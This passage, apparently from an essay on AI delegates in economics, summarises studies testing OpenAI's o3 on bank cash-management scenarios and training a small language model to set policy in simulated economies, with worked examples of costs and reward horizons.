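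The closest example of a narrow delegate is a cash manager. Banks must keep enough money available during the day to make urgent payments, but holding more than they need is expensive. *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025) tests whether OpenAI's o3 model can strike this balance in simple written scenarios.

In one case, the model chose how much money to set aside, at a cost of 1.5%, given the likely payments over three periods. It usually chose $5, which seems right. Setting aside $5 costs about 8 cents on average, including the small risk of a shortfall, compared with 15 cents for $10 and at least 20 cents for setting aside nothing.

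In another scenario, the model had $10 and could make payments of $1 and $2 now. There was a 90% chance that it would receive $2, and a 50% chance that it would need $10 for an urgent payment in the next period. In nine runs out of ten, it made only the $1 payment. Either payment would leave it short of $10 if the $2 didn't arrive, but it could make the larger one and still have $10 if the $2 did. Making the $2 payment would therefore have been better, and paying nothing would have been safer. Aldasoro and Desai also note that the usual answer was not the best one. The model made the same mistake consistently, which is worse at scale than making random mistakes.

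The model did better at recognising when to ask for help. When a client who normally sent $1 million to $5 million requested several transfers of $50 million, a later version tended to refer the matter to a person. This is a sensible division of labour for a narrow delegate, although the test was a written questionnaire, which is much easier than handling a live payment system.

Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, describe how to train a small language model to set policy in six simulated economies. The designers write down the target for each variable, such as inflation or output, and how much each miss matters. The model then picks a policy tool and how far to move it, and is penalized if it exceeds fixed limits. This mandate is more exact than any real central bank's, because it specifies the weight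 on output relative to inflation, which most laws leave open.

The designers also have to choose how many quarters ahead to count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raising interest rates does 1 unit of harm immediately and brings 0.5 units of benefit in every quarter from the fourth onwards. Over four quarters the total benefit is 0.5, so the model should do nothing, but over eight it is 2.5, so the model should act. Dubey and colleagues warn that a model may never learn to act if acting does immediate harm and the model rarely tries policies whose benefits come later. Their standard horizon is eight quarters and the longest they propose to compare is twelve, while the cash manager's decisions all fall within a single day. Neither experiment tests how an AI delegate would handle a choice whose results take decades to appear.
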